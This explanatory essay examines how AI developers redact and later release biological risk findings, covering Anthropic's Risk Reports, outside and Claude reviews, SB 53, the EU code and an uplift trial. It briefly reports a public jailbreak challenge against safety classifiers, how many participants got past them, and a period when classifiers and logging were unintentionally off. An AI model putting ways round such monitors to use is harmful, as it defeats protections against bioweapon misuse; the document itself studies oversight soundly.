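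For the most sensitive levels of data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend "trusted research environments", secure computers that hold the data and run code sent in by scientists. Only results that pass a check can leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. A cleared panel could rerun the analysis behind a secret risk assessment in the same way, without taking a copy. Bloomfield's team also suggests software that flags users who request unusual combinations of datasets, which partly addresses the problem of fragments. The software would work only inside the system, since nobody can monitor how users combine the data with material from elsewhere.

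They acknowledge that their levels rest on an untested assumption about which data give a model which abilities. Some models already predict how well viruses will spread or survive from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If that approach works broadly, the levels would need revising. Judgments about what is safe to release in a risk assessment could become outdated in the same way. A paragraph that reviewers considered safe in 2026 might become useful to an attacker with a better model in 2030, when the reviewers could no longer withdraw it.

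Several other groups have proposed tiers. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, proposes limiting access to software based on how risky a tool is and who wants to use it. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants one tiered system to replace the incompatible agreements that American agencies now use for federal biological data. These plans are mostly about who gets access, and less about when secrecy should end. But under the *Science* version of the data-level proposal, governments would regularly reassess any restrictions as the science changes, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

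Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In terms of the two-rate example, the learning value jumps when doctors need the information, while the hazard may fall because the pathogen is already spreading. The exception depends on officials recognizing the outbreak quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that pandemic, when a delay of even a week could have mattered. Secret assessments need a similar exception. If an agency has a classified study of a pathogen that starts to spread, health officials need its findings that day, regardless of the scheduled release date.

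## Must AI developers ever release the biological risk findings they withhold?

AI developers publish long reports on whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but they withhold parts of them. Apparently nothing obliges them to release those parts later. California requires developers to keep redacted text for five years, and a European code of practice calls for them to keep records for ten, but neither sets a release date, and nor do the companies' own policies.

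### What Anthropic holds back

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain how dangerous the company's models are, how it limits the danger, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic may redact text to obey the law, to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or for reasons the policy does not list. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify each one briefly, but it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

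The policy specifies no date or event that would end a redaction. That is easiest to defend for hazardous biological detail, which can stay dangerous for decades. Some of the other reasons for redaction should weaken within a few years. A training method that was a valuable secret in 2025 may be standard practice by 2028, and a contract with a partner may expire.

One reason for withholding findings, that the analysis is still preliminary, should expire even sooner. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Its redacted *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the internal version contained more about proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". An analysis that was preliminary in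 May 2025 should be finished or abandoned by now. Preliminary analyses are also the most likely to contain mistakes, so critics would learn a good deal from them. The notice explaining the redactions gives no date for reviewing them.

Anthropic still published a good deal of evidence in that report. Its main defense is a set of classifiers, AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first of eight forbidden questions, but only four got answers to all eight, after an estimated 50 hours of work on average. The main weakness of this evidence, which Anthropic pointed out, is that the classifiers it deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to beat.

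Later reports give readers less information about what was withheld. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse. It also redacted commercial secrets where, by its own judgment, revealing them had no "commensurate public benefit". In the first Risk Report, which Anthropic published the same month, one entry in the contents list reads only "[Appendix redacted]", with no indication of the appendix's subject.

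### Who checks the redactions

Anthropic must give at least 200 employees an unredacted copy of each Risk Report. Until July, the policy promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says it made the change because the company has grown and some information relevant to risk is too sensitive to share so widely. Employees who think the public version is misleading can complain anonymously.

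An outside review is compulsory only if a report meets two conditions. It must omit so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge whether its conclusions are right. It must also cover a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Because this definition doesn't depend on biological risk, Anthropic could redact an entire chapter on biological weapons without triggering a compulsory review, as long as its models didn't meet the definition.

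The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, can also request an outside review. It had not done so when the second Risk Report came out on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

The terms of a full review are good. Reviewers see everything Anthropic can legally show them, then say publicly whether they accept the stated reasons for the redactions and whether any redacted passage matters to a disagreement they have with the report. A reviewer could therefore warn the public that redacted evidence didn't support the verdict, without revealing that evidence.

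Anthropic has voluntarily arranged some reviews, most of them involving METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, METR and an internal team read all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a copy of the February 2026 report that included five passages missing from the public version, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

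METR had less material for the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

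All three METR reviews dealt with models that might cause harm on their own or speed up AI research, and none covered biological weapons.

### Claude's review

The most pointed published complaint about over-redaction came from one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos 5, in a 24-minute review included in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave the model access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew.

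Claude called the draft candid and largely faithful, and found no claim that it thought the authors knew to be false. The Next Web describes three criticisms that Claude made. One passage was more reassuring than the evidence justified, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Some test material had also leaked into training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about whether the company's models behave as intended. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

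Anthropic called the criticisms fair and thought the first two deserved more detail if there were more time, but it published the report with the incident still redacted. Readers know roughly how important the incident is because a reviewer with access to it was allowed to comment, but they can't tell whether Claude was right that a safe version was possible.

Claude was hardly an independent reviewer, as it pointed out itself, because Anthropic had trained it and the report was about Claude models. But it had seen internal messages that METR had not, and its complaint is somewhat more credible because it went against Anthropic's decision. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) notes that Claude reviewed the section on misaligned models and not the one on biological weapons. Nobody has published a comparable check of the biological redactions.

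In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research group, object more generally that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic replies that no well-established organizations exist to do regular outside reviews. Williams and Freund answer that the company could help create such organizations by promising to work with them. They still regard the Risk Reports as a real gain, partly because the reports cover models that the public can't use.

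In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was pleasantly surprised by how much the company disclosed, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Anthropic's rule that it must disclose every redaction does not settle that doubt, because an incident that was never written into the report leaves no redaction to disclose.

### A verdict corrected after six months

The biological part of the February report contained an error of this kind, though apparently an unintentional one. Anthropic had rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It later discovered that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people used these platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, producing some 133 million exchanges. The software setting that disabled the classifiers had also switched off the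 logging of suspicious exchanges.

Anthropic then had another Claude model search all the contractors' messages. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. In August the company said the risk in February had been low, rather than very low as it had claimed.

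Releasing the redacted parts of the February report would probably not have exposed this mistake. Anthropic says that the report "did not consider" the contractors' platforms, so it contained nothing about them to redact. Finding the mistake required someone to look at how the software was running. The company found and admitted it within six months, much faster than any embargo in the national archives would have allowed, but outsiders could not have discovered it if Anthropic had kept quiet.

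It is also hard to say how wrong the first verdict was, because "very low" and "low" have no published probabilities from which to calculate a score.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI makes a similar but less detailed promise. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, it commits to publishing the scope of its tests, their results and its reasons for releasing a model. It may redact or summarize these "where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety. The framework lets outside experts test models and advise the company, but sets no date for publishing what OpenAI left out.

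Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, provides mainly for disclosure to governments. If a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities. This may include test results, subject to confidentiality. DeepMind also publishes safety reports on its main models, but it has not promised to release the withheld material after a set time.

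Anthropic's policy is stricter than either in one useful way, since it requires the company to disclose each redaction. A summary can leave out an awkward result without any sign of the omission.

### The duty to keep and the duty to release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The developer may redact the summary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

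Keeping a document makes later release possible, but California lets developers delete redacted passages after five years. A company that redacted a finding in March 2026 could legally destroy it in March 2031, and historians could not consult it after that. American classified records, by contrast, may be opened to the public after 25 years unless someone objects.

The law's wording also seems to leave a larger gap. It requires developers to keep information they redact from a published document. If a company writes a 200-page biological evaluation and publishes a two-page summary with nothing blacked out, then on a plain reading it has redacted nothing, so this rule doesn't require it to keep the full evaluation.

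Keeping the removed text can still discourage dishonesty. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In an investigation, the state could compare a company's published conclusions with the text it removed. Large developers must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. California exempts those summaries from its public records law, so journalists can't obtain them through a records request.

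New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped later critics more than California's SB 53 does. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterward. Those records would have been more useful for checking the accuracy of an old assessment than the redacted sentences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble SB 53, and the rewrite seems to have dropped the requirement about repeatable tests.

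The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give a full report on each of their riskiest models to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

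| Text | What the public gets | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments, with redactions justified | Redacted information, for five years |
| RAISE Act, as rewritten | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
| EU code of practice | Summary, where necessary | Records of tests and safeguards, for ten years after launch |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report, with redactions disclosed | No period stated |

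The European regulator can therefore check the whole assessment while the model is still in use, which no archive rule provides for. But the regulator must protect confidential information, and the code sets no date for making the full report public. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the information that companies must give regulators under SB 53 and the EU code. If so, Anthropic's rivals are writing similar documents that the public doesn't see.

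A legislature could add a sentence to the five-year retention rule requiring developers to publish, when the period ends, everything they redacted except what a reviewer still judges hazardous. Developers would object, sometimes with reason, that trade secrets can last longer than five years. The rule would also need some proof that the redacted text had not changed in the meantime. Anthropic publishes hashes of software flaws it has yet to disclose, but its policy includes no similar measure for the redacted parts of its Risk Reports.

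### Release when a better model appears

A supersession rule, which ends the embargo on a model's evaluations once a more capable model replaces it, would take effect quickly. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and in its 2026 data the leading model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks. The company would probably still be using the same evaluation methods on its next model, so it could act on critics' findings.

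"Replaced" can mean several things. If any company's model can end the embargo, a developer might have to publish because a rival released a better model. If only the developer's own models count, it can choose when the embargo ends. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an internal system, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company has no plans to release. Someone would have to decide whether Model 2 had replaced Mythos 5. Customers also often keep using an old model after a new one surpasses it.

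Replacing a model also does little to reduce the hazard of publishing findings about it. If the old model could help with a dangerous task, its successor can probably help at least as well, so an attacker could still learn from the finding what to ask. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its 2025 protections, and a trick that beat one version of a safeguard classifier may work on the next. Developers also reuse test questions. Once these are public, later models may learn the answers in training, and a high score will no longer show that a model is dangerous.

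Open-weight models make early disclosure riskier because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. They trail the best closed models by about four months, or 17 weeks. If a company published its findings after seven weeks, attackers would know which tasks to try about ten weeks before they could download a comparable model.

Waiting until an open-weight model catches up might therefore be a better trigger than supersession. By then, keeping quiet about the closed model's abilities protects the public less, because anyone can test the open one. The trigger is imperfect because an open model can match a closed one on a general index and still be worse at biology, especially if its developer removed biological data from the training material. Even after an open model catches up, the company should probably keep the method secret. A four-month wait is still short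 enough for the assessors to learn from their critics.

### What it takes to score an assessment

Real evidence is less clear than the university trial in the invented example at the start, which contradicted the company's 90% forecast. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the laboratory trial mentioned in the first section. They divided 153 novices into a group with access to mid-2025 language models and a group with only the internet.

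Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so one more success in the model group would have made the counts equal. Because so few people completed all the tasks, the researchers also estimated the effect of model access on a typical single task. Access multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

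That interval includes a modest reduction in success, no effect and more than a doubling. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at all and a 13% chance that they at least doubled success. A critic can use these figures to calculate a forecast's expected Brier score.

| What "uplift" means | Chance that it is true, given the trial | Expected score of a 90% forecast | Expected score of a 20% forecast |
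|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 85% | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| At least a doubling | 13% | 0.71 | 0.12 |

A team that wrote "90%" would look good under one definition and terrible under the other, so it would have to choose the definition beforehand and include it in the assessment. The team would also need to specify the model, whether safeguards were on, who would use it, and how long they would have.

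Definitions can also change while an assessment is in force. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company said that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, though they might have met the old one. Anthropic has reasons for the change and records it in a public changelog, so a careful critic can apply the right definition to each report.

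Trials also have to be bigger. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. With about 76 in each group, it would miss a real doubling about 70% of the time. The analysis of single tasks gets more information from the same people but still leaves a wide interval.

### Why the trial doesn't refute the precautions

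When developers added biological safeguards in 2025, they had not predicted that a trial would find large uplift. Anyone who saw only the headline result might miss this and conclude that the developers had been wrong to add them. Anthropic applied its protections to models that had crossed its threshold or for which it had not ruled this out, and wrote that the danger was "uncertain and not yet empirically established". OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

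A precaution can be sensible even if the danger is unlikely. If safeguards would prevent a loss 100 times their cost should the model prove dangerous, they are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. The trial leaves a 13% chance of a doubling on a typical task. That isn't the chance of a catastrophe, which would depend on much else, but the trial doesn't rule out dangerous uplift.

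The trial also tested a narrower question than the one that worried Anthropic. The company's threshold covered groups as well as individuals, and it included people with basic scientific training. Results for mid-2025 models can't show what later models do.

The trial should still change minds somewhat. About 95% of the novices with access to an AI model failed to complete the core tasks, so anyone who had confidently expected AI to make most novices competent in the laboratory was wrong.

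Almost no result could refute the claim "We cannot rule it out." Anthropic's current policy commits the company to keeping or strengthening its protections and does not name any result that would let it relax them. That may be the right choice, but critics can't tell how much evidence the company would need to change its position.

A developer could make its withheld assessment easier to judge later without being less cautious. For example, it could estimate a 10% chance that its model at least doubles novices' success, explain that it is adding safeguards because the harm would be so great, and state what trial result would persuade it to remove them. Critics could later score the 10% estimate and separately argue about whether the safeguards were justified.
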